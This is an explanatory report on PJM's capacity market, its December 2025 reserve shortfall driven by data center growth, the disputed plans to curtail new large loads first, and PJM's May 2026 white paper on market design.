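# PJM's May 2026 white paper on power market design and the plan to curtail new large loads first

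## How PJM buys reliability, and why its reserves ran short

PJM Interconnection operates the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity markets across 13 US states and Washington, DC, an area with more than 67 million people (PJM, 2025). In a white paper published on May 6, 2026, "Powering Reliability Through Market Design", PJM concluded that its market for securing enough power plants no longer attracts new supply fast enough to keep up with data centers. It described three ways to change that market but recommended none. One, which PJM was already developing separately, would let new data centers connect without bringing new supply, on the condition that they lose power first in a shortage. PJM filed a version of that plan with federal regulators in August 2026, and they rejected it in October.

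### Energy and capacity

A power plant in PJM earns money mainly from two products, energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity the plant generates, which it sells by the megawatt-hour. Capacity is a commitment to be available during a future year, and the plant gets paid for that commitment even if it hardly runs. Capacity payments exist because a plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days may never recover its costs from energy sales. Economists call this shortfall "missing money".

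*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, traces how PJM came to buy capacity through a market. Utilities once had to own or contract for enough plants themselves. When states opened retail supply to competition in the 1990s, many suppliers owned no plants, so in 1999 PJM set up a daily market where they could buy capacity. Prices stayed near zero, far too low to pay for new plants. In 2007 PJM replaced it with the present capacity market, which sets a price for one year at a time, several years ahead. New Jersey's regulator objected that a price that changed every year would be too uncertain to finance new plants. It lost before FERC (the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission) and then in court, and PJM still bought enough capacity at its auctions for well over a decade.

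### How much to buy

PJM aims for resource adequacy, which means having enough supply to meet demand, with a reserve, at nearly all times. Its target is the 1-in-10 standard, under which supply should fall short on average no more than once in ten years, or 0.1 days per year. The convention goes back to papers from the 1940s. It is crude because it counts shortages regardless of size, so a one-hour shortfall counts the same as one that lasts all day. PJM buys this level of reliability for every customer in every zone, and the curtailment plan would have made an exception for some new customers.

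To turn the standard into megawatts, PJM simulates 40,300 years of operation, using 31 years of weather records and assumptions about how often plants fail. It adjusts installed capacity in the simulation until shortages average 0.1 days per year. The reserve margin is the percentage by which that capacity exceeds forecast peak demand. The target for June 2027 to May 2028 was 20%.

Some resources are more likely than others to be available when needed, so PJM buys unforced capacity (UCAP), the megawatts it credits to a resource after allowing for the chance that it is unavailable. For 2027/2028, 100 MW of batteries that can discharge for eight hours count as 70 MW. These ratings can change sharply from one auction to the next. The rating for demand response, in which customers are paid for promising to use less power, rose from 69% to 92% between two successive auctions, largely because PJM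 began requiring those customers to be available to cut their use in every hour of the year.

*27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025), a presentation to PJM's members, gives an average rating of 77.2% across all resources for 2027/2028. PJM wants installed capacity equal to 120% of peak demand, and multiplying that by the average rating gives a factor of 0.926. Applied to a forecast peak of 164,579 MW, this factor gives a requirement of 152,400 MW of UCAP. The requirement is lower than the peak because UCAP counts plant at its rating rather than its full installed capacity, and it corresponds to roughly 197,000 MW of installed plant.

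### How an auction clears

PJM buys most of this capacity in the Base Residual Auction, which it normally holds about three years before the delivery year begins on June 1. Delays have shortened this lead time, and the auction for 2027/2028 took place only about 18 months ahead. Most existing plants must offer their capacity, but participation is optional for demand response. PJM ranks the offers from lowest to highest price to form a supply curve.

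Most households and businesses pay retail rates and don't see wholesale prices, so they can't show what reliability is worth to them. PJM therefore draws the market's demand curve on their behalf. On the current version, as Lahvis and colleagues describe it, the price stays at its maximum until PJM has bought 99% of the requirement, falls to half the maximum at 101.5%, and reaches zero at 106%. PJM derives the maximum from the estimated cost of building a new gas turbine, less part of what the turbine would earn by selling energy. With a requirement of 152,400 MW, the price drops from its maximum to half over about 3,800 MW, so a modest change in forecast demand can move it a long way.

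PJM sets a single price where the two curves cross, and every successful seller receives it. If the offers run out before they meet the demand curve, PJM draws a vertical line up from the last offer and uses the price where that line meets the curve, according to the law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report. Load-serving entities, the utilities and retail suppliers that buy wholesale power for end customers, pay that price for their share of the requirement and recover the cost through bills. A few utilities opt out of the auction and cover their whole requirement with their own resources.

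### What happens in a shortage

Missing the target in an auction makes it more likely that the control room will have to use its emergency procedures on a very hot or cold day, but it does not by itself cause blackouts. The manual that PJM (2026) revised in June lists ten steps in their most probable order, though dispatchers may change that order.

PJM starts with pre-emergency load management, in which customers who have signed up to be paid for reducing demand must do so on 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice. Emergency load management comes next and works in much the same way. As reserves fall further, PJM warns its members, runs generators above their normal economic limits, buys emergency energy from neighboring grids and asks volunteers to use less. Utilities turn off non-essential lights and equipment in their own buildings. If events move quickly, PJM can order every generator to full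 output at once. It can also have utilities lower the voltage on local lines, usually by 5%, though in recent tests this reduced demand across the region by only 0.7%.

The June revision added a measure aimed at data centers. With an order from the US Department of Energy, PJM can call on large customers to be ready to switch to their backup generators within 15 minutes. According to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, PJM would do so only after using all available generation and load management, and before reducing voltage or cutting power to any customers.

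The last step is a manual load dump, in which utilities cut off customers who never agreed to it. PJM divides the cut among only the zones that lack capacity, in proportion to their shortfalls. Local utilities have five minutes to carry out the order. Their plans must recognize priority loads such as hospitals, police stations, wastewater plants and the gas facilities that feed power stations. The manual also calls for rotating the outages when feasible, so that no neighborhood stays dark throughout. The cuts do not depend on when a customer connected to the grid or whether that customer's arrival helped cause the shortage.

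### Who decides what

The Federal Power Act splits authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission, while states keep control over power plants, local distribution lines and retail service, including household rates. PJM's market rules are part of a tariff on file with FERC, and PJM must file any change to the tariff there.

Courts have enforced this boundary. In 2011 New Jersey, still doubtful about the capacity market, ordered its utilities to sign 15-year contracts with the developers of new power plants. The developers had to sell into PJM's auction but would receive a price the state's program had fixed. A federal appeals court struck the program down in 2014 because it amounted to setting a wholesale price, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar Maryland program two years later. States can still pay for power plants,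 as long as the payment does not depend on the plant's success in the auction. A curtailment rule raises the same problem from the federal side, since a federally regulated grid operator would be deciding how reliable a retail customer's service is.

PJM's members (utilities, plant owners, large customers and others) debate and vote, while an independent board decides what to file on major market changes. PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) describes one example. The board asked members for their views on extending a limit on auction prices, received survey responses along with support from the White House and the governors of all 13 states, and announced its decision on February 12, 2026. PJM filed the proposal with FERC two weeks later. Operating manuals change through a simpler process. A members' committee endorsed the June emergency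 revisions on June 24, and they took effect immediately.

### From $28.92 to the price cap

Capacity in PJM was cheap for years, but then the price rose roughly ninefold between two auctions. The prices and reserve margins below come from PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The yearly cost is the price multiplied by 100 MW and 365 days.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Yearly cost of 100 MW of UCAP | Reserve margin bought |
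|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $1.1 million | 21.7% |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $9.9 million | 18.6% |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 (cap) | $12.0 million | 18.9% |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 (cap) | $12.2 million | 14.4% |

At the 2027/2028 factor of 0.926, a data center that draws 100 MW at the system's peak needs 92.6 MW of UCAP. This capacity costs about $11.3 million a year, not including energy.

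Rising demand forecasts explain much of the jump, but rule changes explain some of it. A stricter method of crediting resources, introduced for 2025/2026, and related changes reduced the supply PJM counted by about 2,600 MW without closing any plants. Total auction payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, partly because Dominion, the large Virginia utility, returned to the auction after covering its own requirement outside it.

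Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, responded with a complaint to FERC. To resolve it, PJM proposed a price collar, a temporary cap and floor on auction prices, which FERC (2025) accepted in April 2025 for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 delivery years. The cap lowered the maximum price from about $500 per megawatt-day to about $325. The floor, at about $175, protected sellers against a collapse in prices, but only the cap has affected prices so far. The figures in the table are odd because PJM set the cap at $256.75 per megawatt-day of installed capacity and converted it to UCAP using the rating of a new gas turbine, which was 78% in one year and 77% in the next.

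PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the price limits saved customers $3.2 billion for 2026/2027, Utility Dive reported. For 2027/2028, PJM reran the auction without the limits and got a price of $529.80 and a total bill $9.9 billion higher. The extra money would have bought only about 800 MW more capacity. PJM cautioned that it could not know how sellers would have changed their offers in an uncapped auction, and a single rerun doesn't show how several years of higher prices might affect investment. Still, sellers had offered hardly any unsold capacity at prices just above the cap.

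On April 28, 2026, FERC extended the cap and floor to the 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 delivery years, reasoning that they would dampen price swings while PJM worked on more fundamental reform. PJM (2026) had told FERC that it would evaluate investment incentives with its members by the end of the year and settle on an approach for 2030/2031 onward. One FERC commissioner, who supported the extension but sympathized with those who had protested it, said PJM's price signals "cannot do the job alone" because states control siting and much of procurement. PJM (2026) announced that the next auction, in July 2026, also cleared at the cap and again fell short, by 6,831 MW.

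### The December 2025 shortfall

The auction for 2026/2027 had met its requirement with just 139 MW to spare, according to PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). In December 2025 the cushion was gone. PJM bought 134,478 MW for 2027/2028, and the utilities outside the auction brought another 11,299 MW. The total was about 6,500 MW below the requirement, the first miss since the capacity market began in 2007. The reserve margin came to 14.4% against the 20% target, a gap of 5.6 percentage points. (PJM's first announcement also gave a margin of 14.8% and a gap of 6,623 MW. The higher margin includes the utilities outside the auction, and the larger gap leaves out a small adjustment for customers who cut their use when prices rise.)

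If an auction falls more than one percentage point short of the reserve target, PJM must investigate. Three such auctions in a row would trigger a special backstop auction, though PJM would first have to make a filing with FERC. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) names surging demand as the main cause and also cites local permitting, slow supply chains, the price collar, and delays that now occur after projects leave PJM's connection queue.

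Much of the shortfall arises because data centers can be connected faster than power plants can be built. A very large data center can start drawing power within 12 to 18 months. The development schedule for a new gas plant has grown from 24 months to 44, and the wait for turbines and large transformers has grown from about 18 months to three to four years. PJM also had no spare capacity when the boom in demand began. Owners retired about 54,000 MW of plants between 2011 and 2023, and new gas plants easily replaced them while demand was flat. For 2027/2028, forecast peak demand rose by 5,250 MW from the year before, while new plants and upgrades in the auction added 774 MW of unforced capacity (UCAP).

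PJM was assessing its own performance when it argued that its reforms had cleared the connection queue's backlog and that the remaining obstacles lay elsewhere. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24,000 MW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, which gives PJM's argument some support. Yet PJM concedes in the same report that any project able to open by June 2027 had probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, under the old process. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that gas projects waited an average of 7.4 years between applying and obtaining an agreement. The queue may well be fixed for future projects, but it very likely helped cause this shortfall. The case for blaming the price cap is weaker, at least for this auction. About 810 MW, roughly an eighth of the gap, failed to sell because the offers were above the cap.

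There is little disagreement that data centers account for most of the growth in demand. PJM's board attributed about 30,000 of the 32,000 MW of peak growth it expected between 2024 and 2030 to them, or 94%. The share was even higher for the year before the December auction, at 5,100 of 5,250 MW, according to the retail supplier Calpine Energy Solutions' summary, *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). In a January 2026 report that Maize quotes in *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*, the market monitor called data center growth "the primary reason" for rising demand forecasts, the tight market and the shortfall.

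The monitor also estimated how much data centers add to everyone else's costs by recalculating each auction without them. For 2027/2028, data centers raised total payments by 65.5% and the amount of capacity bought by 1.0%. Utility Dive reported that the increase in payments was $6.5 billion of a $16.4 billion bill, or 40%. Of that increase, $6.2 billion was for data centers that did not yet exist but might be running by the delivery year. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for 46% of the total bill over the four auctions through July 2026.

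Customers are therefore paying now based on a forecast whose accuracy has varied. PJM builds it largely from local utilities' reports of the large customers they expect. Lahvis and colleagues note that in the summer of 2025, large loads exceeded the forecasts by 14% around Chicago and 12% in Dominion's territory. They were 12% below forecast in one New Jersey utility's area, and in three other zones the predicted load did not appear at all.

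## August 2025 to April 2026: the first curtailment proposals and the order for a review

In August 2025, four months before the capacity auction that fell short, PJM first proposed cutting off new data centers before other customers. On August 8 its board opened an accelerated debate among members called the Critical Issue Fast Path. In the letter announcing it, PJM (2025) aimed to file new rules with FERC in December, in time for the 2028/2029 auction.

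### Non-capacity-backed load

Ten days later, *Large Load Additions PJM Conceptual Proposal and Request for Member Feedback*, by PJM executives Bresler and Horger (2025), described a new class of customer called non-capacity-backed load. A data center in this class would pay nothing for capacity, and PJM would buy none on its behalf. In exchange, PJM could cut off the data center in a shortage before calling on the customers it pays to reduce demand. The proposal covered new loads of 50 MW or more, except hospitals and other critical loads. A data center could keep its load out of the class by contracting for new generation or joining a demand response program, up to the capacity PJM credited to either.

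PJM would ask for volunteers first. It would make participation mandatory only if the auction attracted too little supply and large loads accounted for the gap. In one of Bresler and Horger's examples, PJM needs 135,000 MW and has 130,000. New large loads total 7,500 MW, of which 500 MW have their own supply or take part in demand response and 2,500 MW volunteer. PJM is still 2,500 MW short, so it spreads that amount over the remaining 4,500 MW of large loads. An area with 1,500 MW of them has a third of the total, so its share is 833 MW. PJM then lowers its requirement to 130,000 MW to match the existing supply, and large loads go without the other 5,000 MW.

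During a shortage, PJM would instruct the local utility to open the breaker feeding a new data center. Large loads already in service could also be required to curtail if curtailing the new ones did not make up the shortfall.

PJM argued that a data center could profit from the exchange. At a capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, it would save $118,625 a year for each megawatt. Diesel for backup generators costs about $284 per megawatt-hour, so the site could run them for 417 hours a year before losing money. A 500 MW site that ran them for 50 hours a year would save a net $52 million. The estimate counts only fuel costs and applies only to a site with enough backup generation to cover the load PJM might cut. Members also asked whether air pollution permits would allow the generators to run that often.

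### The objections, and PJM's retreat

Utility Dive reported that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that represents Google, Meta and Microsoft, accused PJM of exceeding its jurisdiction and omitting details customers needed to judge whether the plan was feasible. Amazon wanted PJM to drop the plan and offer faster connections to data centers that chose to bring their own power supply. The Digital Power Network, a group of Bitcoin miners and other computing companies, would accept the plan only if it was voluntary and temporary and participants were paid.

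Constellation, a large owner of power plants, also argued that the plan was discriminatory, that it would let PJM dictate the terms of retail service, which is a matter for the states, and that it would gut utilities' duty under state law to serve new customers. An unnamed member in PJM's *Stakeholder Comments* (2025) objected to penalizing customers "based solely on their size and when they showed up". Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, said national reliability standards do not allow a grid operator to plan routine cuts to one class of customer as a substitute for enough supply.

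Power suppliers worried about the auction price, because removing demand lowers it whenever supply is short, which is when a high price should be attracting new plants. East Kentucky Power Cooperative warned that this would amount to a price cap and deter investors. In *Large Load Additions Stakeholder Feedback*, Horger (2025) replied for PJM that the price would still exceed the estimated net cost of a new plant, and that the risk of losing power might push data centers to arrange new supply more effectively than a high price would. LS Power, another plant owner, doubted that there was a problem to solve, since the reserve margin stayed above 10% for several auctions in its modeling. The reserve margin in the December auction was consistent with that forecast but well below PJM's target.

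The market monitor doubted that data centers would accept curtailment when they want power 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. Utilities said that some of them have no control room staffed around the clock, and that several customers often share a breaker, so opening it to cut off a data center could also black out its neighbors.

The governors of Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania thought the plan was unpredictable and asked for better forecasts and faster connection of new generation. Consumer groups complained that it did too little to help with household bills. According to PA Environment Digest (2025), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated that the public would pay more than $20 billion a year from 2028 through at least 2032 under PJM's September version.

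That version, which Horger (2025) presented in *Large Load Additions PJM CIFP initial proposal and Alternatives considered* on September 15, answered some of the companies' points. PJM would no longer count existing large loads when it worked out how much to assign. It would give each area a number of megawatts and leave utilities and states to choose the customers. The total would be either the shortage or the planned large loads without their own supply, whichever was smaller. With a shortage of 2,500 MW and only 500 MW of such loads, PJM would assign 500 MW and remain 2,000 MW short. PJM had considered relying on volunteers alone but feared that too few would come forward. On jurisdiction, it argued that it could not refuse a customer or demand new generation but could order utilities to reduce load in an emergency.

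Two weeks later PJM dropped the mandatory part. Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions CIFP Update*, cited "clear, overall stakeholder concern" about it. PJM folded the voluntary part into demand response and a similar program, price responsive demand. Customers in the latter program agree to use less when energy prices reach a set level, so PJM buys less capacity for them. The October package also included stricter checks on forecasts and a faster route for new power plants to connect. It no longer specified which customers would lose power first if too few volunteered.

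### Twelve proposals and no winner

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wanted large data centers to bring their own new generation and to wait in a queue until the grid had the capacity and transmission to serve them. Its *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025) presented this as a market solution that avoided "a massive wealth transfer" from other customers.

The governors of Pennsylvania, Maryland, New Jersey and Virginia joined the Data Center Coalition in proposing a voluntary plan. It offered faster connections to data centers that built or contracted for generation equal to their consumption, and it would have extended the cap on capacity prices. Its backers argued that PJM had neither the authority nor the need to require new capacity.

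State consumer advocates disagreed on both points. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2025), writing for a group that grew to six offices, proposed that every large load be matched with new capacity in its own part of the grid, available when the load connects. Large loads without it would lose power at the start of a shortage, before PJM called on demand response. If PJM still had to order blackouts, all large loads except those that counted as critical would lose power before any other customer. They would keep paying for capacity throughout. The office argued that a mandatory rule could not harm data centers if they really would bring enough supply voluntarily.

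The PJM Legislators Collaborative, a bipartisan group of state lawmakers, worked with NRDC on a somewhat softer version that would let a large load accept interruptible service instead of bringing capacity. The consumer advocates opposed that option. The PJM Legislators Collaborative (2025) argued that its package would encourage economic development while protecting ratepayers.

PJM's members voted on 12 proposals on November 19. Each of five sectors (plant owners, transmission owners, electric distributors, end-use customers and other suppliers) had one point, which was split in proportion to its yes and no votes. A proposal needed two-thirds of the five points, about 3.33, to pass. The scores below come from PJM's *Minutes* (2025).

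| Sponsor | Main approach to new large loads | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative | Change the rules for price responsive demand only | 2.333 |
| Market monitor | Make them wait until the grid can serve them | 1.994 |
| PJM | Better forecasts, voluntary flexibility, faster connection of new plants | 1.933 |
| Governors, Data Center Coalition, Exelon and PPL | Reward those that bring generation | 1.904 |
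| Consumer advocates | Require new capacity and cut off those without it first | 1.123 |
| State legislators and NRDC | Bring new capacity or accept interruption | 1.012 |

The proposal with the most support was also the narrowest. It dealt with a single program and left the larger dispute alone.

PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025) shows 27 members in favor of PJM's own package, 40 against and 46 abstaining. Nine of the ten end-use customers that took a side voted no, and all nine were consumer advocates. Amazon voted yes. Four of the six transmission owners that voted no (Exelon, PPL, PSEG and Dominion's Virginia utility) were backing rival proposals, so the low score partly reflects the number of alternatives. The monitor's package, by contrast, had support from 80% of the end-use customers that took a side and from no transmission owners (PJM, 2025).

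The vote was only advisory, so the board could choose among the proposals or write its own. Tom Rutigliano of NRDC told the Southern Maryland Chronicle, in *Members of America's Largest Power Grid Can't Agree* (2025), that the vote "reflected a very divided industry". On December 3 six governors complained to the board that the process had produced neither consensus nor protection for customers. PA Environment Digest's *On The Eve Of New PJM Capacity Auction* (2025) lists them as the governors of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia. They asked the board to act decisively to bring in new generation and to hold one more auction under the price cap. PJM missed its December target for filing with FERC.

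### The board's letter of January 16, 2026

A month after the auction shortfall, the board announced its decision in PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). The board refused to create a queue for large loads or otherwise limit their connection, and noted that states have jurisdiction over connecting retail customers. It gave PJM's staff five instructions and asked members for advice on a sixth matter.

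The board's first instruction was to improve load forecasts. State regulators would be able to review the large loads that utilities reported. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project, so utilities would have to ask their customers about duplicate requests. If a utility gave neither a count nor a good explanation, PJM would remove all such requests from the forecast unless they had a firm contract. PJM might also bring in an outside reviewer. The board wanted the changes in place for the 2027 forecast.

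The next measure, which the board called "bring your own new generation", would be voluntary. PJM later broadened it to bring your own new capacity (BYONC). To encourage it, PJM would open an Expedited Interconnection Track by August 2026, offering new plants a connection agreement about ten months after they applied. A plant would have to provide more than 250 MW of unforced capacity (UCAP), begin operating within three years and pay for all the grid upgrades it required. PJM would accept ten applications a year. Plants without a contract to serve a large load could also apply, but their deposit would be $20,000 per megawatt, twice the rate for plants with one.

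The third instruction, Connect and Manage, led to the curtailment plan that PJM filed in August 2026. If a load-serving entity's new large loads exceeded the new generation available to offset them, PJM could have the excess curtailed before it used pre-emergency load management. (The letter's opening summary mentions emergency demand response, a later step, but the main text and PJM's report to FERC four days later both specify the pre-emergency step.) The board wanted to save demand response for when it was really needed, because using it much more often could drive away the customers who provide it. It also wanted to give new loads a reason to secure capacity or become flexible. PJM would calculate how many megawatts to curtail and warn utilities of their likely share, and the utilities would choose which customers to cut. The board expected curtailments to be rare, with data centers switching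 to backup generators for a limited number of hours a year.

The board credited this idea to the legislators and the consumer advocates, whose proposals had each won less than a quarter of the available points. It adopted their order of curtailment but, unlike the consumer advocates, would not require anyone to bring new capacity.

Connect and Manage also differed from the 2025 proposal in who paid. Large loads subject to it would stay in the capacity market and pay for capacity like other customers. The board reasoned that supply was so tight that removing them would probably leave the price at its maximum, so PJM would buy the same capacity at the same price and fewer customers would share the bill. Keeping large loads in the market protects households, but it takes away the saving that PJM had offered data centers in August, even though they would still lose power first.

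The board set a deadline of the end of 2026 for these rules and sent them to PJM's ordinary consensus process, but reserved the right to speed it up. In its *Informational Report* (2026), filed with FERC on January 20, PJM acknowledged "disappointing performance" from the customers it had called on to reduce demand in the summer of 2025. It expected to need them more often as reserves shrank. Having a new group of customers to cut first would therefore reduce PJM's reliance on them.

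The fourth instruction was for a Reliability Backstop Procurement, a one-off purchase of capacity outside the normal auctions. The board told staff to start designing it immediately instead of waiting for three auctions in a row to fall short of the capacity needed. The purchase would cover the full reliability requirement, and the board suggested charging load-serving entities whose growth had left them short of capacity. The board did not want PJM to become a permanent buyer of long-term contracts.

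The white paper came from the fifth instruction, a review of investment incentives across PJM's markets. The board observed that the auction offers a price for one year, while the plants it is meant to attract last for decades. It noted that many projects with signed connection agreements were not moving quickly to construction despite record prices. Price swings, outside intervention and frequent rule changes had made investors warier, and plant owners were relying more on long-term contracts. Staff were to analyze how the energy, reserve and capacity markets could change together, finish in the first half of 2026, and then draw up a work plan with members.

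Finally, the board asked members whether it should extend the price cap and floor, which it decided to do in February.

### What the White House and the governors wanted

On the same day as the board's letter, the Trump administration and state governors issued a Statement of Principles for PJM. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it at the White House with the governors of Pennsylvania, Maryland, Ohio and Virginia. All 13 governors in the region supported it, according to *Pres. Trump's Admin, Gov. Shapiro, States Push Grid Operator for Reforms* (2026). The signatories called for an emergency capacity auction and wanted large new customers to pay for the generation built for them. PJM told FERC that it would consider the principles when designing the backstop.

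Even some power producers welcomed the division of costs. Mac McFarland, chief executive of Talen Energy, agreed that those who use electricity should pay for it, in one of the endorsements that Governor Josh Shapiro's office gathered in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Major Utilities, Large Power Producers, Leading Tech Companies, and Experts All Endorse*. Deciding how PJM could bill a retail customer was harder. The board had proposed charging load-serving entities and letting them pass the cost on under state law. In a later letter published by the Maryland Governor's Office, governors said they preferred that PJM charge new data centers directly. They made an exception for states such as Virginia if regulators there had already created a separate rate for large customers.

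### The complaint over connecting large loads

On November 25, 2025, six days after the members' vote, the market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could add large data centers only when it had enough transmission and capacity to serve them reliably. It also asked FERC to order PJM to put this condition in its tariff. The monitor argued that PJM owes reliable service to every customer and that connecting loads it could not serve would make service worse for the others.

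Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Maryland, Illinois, Delaware and Ohio supported the complaint. As RTO Insider reported in *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), they argued that PJM's reviews of new connections were a rubber stamp if PJM could never refuse a connection. New Jersey's utility regulator thought states could not handle the matter alone, because a data center in one state can raise costs and weaken reliability in another.

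Shapiro agreed with the monitor that PJM had no way to moderate demand growth, which was raising prices and reducing reliability. But he opposed "rationing" connections. He wanted PJM to bring new capacity online faster and give large loads incentives to accept curtailment. His approach would let a state keep attracting data centers, but it depends on new plants opening soon or enough data centers agreeing to be flexible. The monitor's rule would have protected existing customers even if neither happened, but it would have turned away or delayed investment.

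Data center companies and power producers also opposed the complaint, as did NRDC and the Sierra Club, which share many of the consumer advocates' concerns about cost. The two environmental groups found the request too vague and thought it would intrude on state authority. They also feared it would limit PJM's ability to stop data centers from shifting costs to other customers. PJM saw the complaint as an attempt to narrow its choices while its board was still deciding.

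FERC unanimously denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, the monitor had to prove that PJM's existing rules were unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, or that PJM was breaking its tariff or the law. FERC found that the monitor had proved neither. It reasoned that national standards require PJM to work out how much capacity it needs and to identify shortfalls, but not to fix them.

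FERC rejected the complaint because the monitor had failed to prove its case, so PJM could probably still propose a limit on connections itself. NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* quotes the commissioners as writing that their rejection was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues". They also said that they were already considering some of those issues in other cases and expected further filings from PJM, including one on Connect and Manage.

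## May 2026: what the white paper says went wrong

PJM published "Powering Reliability Through Market Design" on May 6, 2026. Its staff wrote the roughly 70-page paper in response to the board's January order to review investment incentives. Chief executive David Mills said the task was to find out whether the assumptions behind the market still held and, if not, what valid ones would require. PJM (2026) presented the paper as the basis for discussion with governments and its members, with permanent proposals to follow.

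PJM deliberately made no recommendation. In the foreword, Mills explained that the choices concerned "what consumers owe each other, what investors can rely on" and the future of the shared reliability compact more than engineering, though he expected some readers to attribute the lack of a recommendation to institutional caution (quoted in Tribulski, 2026, *Overview of Powering Reliability through Market Design Workshops*). The compact is PJM's term for the principle that all customers receive, and pay for, one common standard of reliability. Mills thought the decisions belonged to state regulators and legislatures, FERC, and consumers and their advocates. He also wrote that a wholesale market depends above all on legitimacy (Camacho, 2026, *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*).

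Six days later FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, told PJM's annual meeting that the region needed new generation "NOW", according to the law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance*.

The paper describes three frameworks for discussion and endorses none, so it is not a proposal to cut off data centers, although Utility Dive reported that PJM had "proposed" the frameworks. One of them would ration reliability among customers or regions. The plan to curtail large new loads first, Connect and Manage, came from the board's January letter, and PJM was already developing it with members. The paper treats that plan as an early example of the rationing option.

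PJM did take some positions, though. In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, a set of slides with the same title as the paper, PJM's chief economist, Walter Graf (2026), told members that work on the order of curtailment was necessary whichever option the region chose. All three options also rely on markets, which PJM considered the most cost-effective way out of the shortage. The options do not include making data centers wait until there is enough supply, which the market monitor wanted.

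### Why PJM needed a capacity market

PJM's argument starts with two features that set electricity apart from other commodities. The first is that customers barely respond to wholesale prices, because most never see them. In most markets, a higher price reduces demand until it matches supply, but when electricity is short, the grid operator may have to cut people off instead.

The second feature is that the grid cannot favor customers whose suppliers planned ahead, because power flows according to physics regardless of contracts. Two retail suppliers may have customers on the same street, where one supplier contracted years ago for all the capacity its customers need and the other contracted for none. If the local utility has to cut power to the street, both sets of customers lose it. The second supplier has saved money without giving its customers worse service, so the first has little reason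 to keep paying for capacity. If enough suppliers reason this way, there will be too few power plants to serve everyone.

PJM dealt with this free-rider problem long before it had a capacity market. From 1974 to 1999, according to Lahvis and colleagues' account of the paper, each utility had to show two years ahead that it would have enough capacity or pay a charge based on the cost of a new gas turbine. That worked for utilities that owned plants and had captive customers. Retail competition then brought in many suppliers without plants or captive customers.

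Suppliers might buy too little capacity because of free riding, and the missing-money argument explains why the energy market doesn't pay for it instead. In principle, energy prices could rise so high during a shortage that a plant could recover its costs in a few hours a year. But the rules limit those prices, partly to stop generators from exploiting a shortage and partly because very high prices cause a political backlash.

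PJM estimated that a new gas turbine needs revenue of $663 per megawatt-day in its first year, or about $242,000 per megawatt for the year. If the turbine ran for only 50 hours that year, it would have to earn about $4,840 per megawatt-hour on top of its running costs. If prices were capped below that level and the turbine had no other income, nobody would build it, even if the grid depended on it during those 50 hours.

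The capacity market was meant to solve both problems. It pays plants the money they miss because energy prices are capped, and it requires nearly every load-serving entity to contribute. Graf compares it to a pooled insurance policy that PJM buys on behalf of all customers. Wilson (2016), in *"Missing Money" Revisited*, a paper for the American Public Power Association, describes the original design as a residual measure that PJM would use only as needed, to make up for transitional flaws in its other markets.

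PJM says its market worked for nearly 20 years. Owners retired more than 50 GW of aging plants without causing blackouts, and private investors built more than 40 GW of new ones without guarantees from ratepayers. Customers signed up for nearly 10 GW of demand response. This is a good record, though flat demand helped for much of the period. PJM also claims that the market cost less than the alternative would have, which is harder to judge.

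Graf lists the conditions PJM designed the market for: demand and retirements that changed gradually, plants that took about three years to build, and investors willing to rely on a price set one year at a time. New Jersey's regulator, which lost in court, had doubted from the beginning that investors would rely on such a price, and PJM now has much the same doubt.

### What changed

Graf says a data center can connect to the grid in two to three years, while a new power plant takes at least four years and often six or more. PJM's earlier report on the auction shortfall put the time for data centers at only 12 to 18 months. PJM expects summer peak demand to rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030 and 222 GW in 2036. Graf expects the imbalance to last about a decade.

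Building a plant also costs much more than it did. PJM estimates that the capital cost of a combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine, has roughly doubled. The cost of a simple gas turbine has risen by more than half. Lahvis and colleagues found reported costs of $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants due in 2026 and 2027, and $2,000 or more for later ones. Some estimates from early 2026 were around $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 billion for a 1,000 MW plant.

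Turbines are a large part of the problem. At the end of 2025, worldwide orders were 110 GW, but manufacturers could make only 60 to 70 GW. The three main manufacturers (GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens) are expanding cautiously because they built too many factories in past booms and don't know how long this one will last. The power plant developers waiting for the turbines are similarly cautious.

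PJM's auctions still assume lower costs than these. PJM bases its demand curve on what the paper calls the administrative cost of new entry, a bottom-up estimate that it deliberately smooths to keep the curve stable. For the 2028/2029 auction, it assumed $1,419 per kilowatt for a combined-cycle plant. The paper contrasts this with the empirical cost of new entry, which comes from actual projects, financing documents and manufacturers' prices. PJM acknowledges that the empirical figure is now higher.

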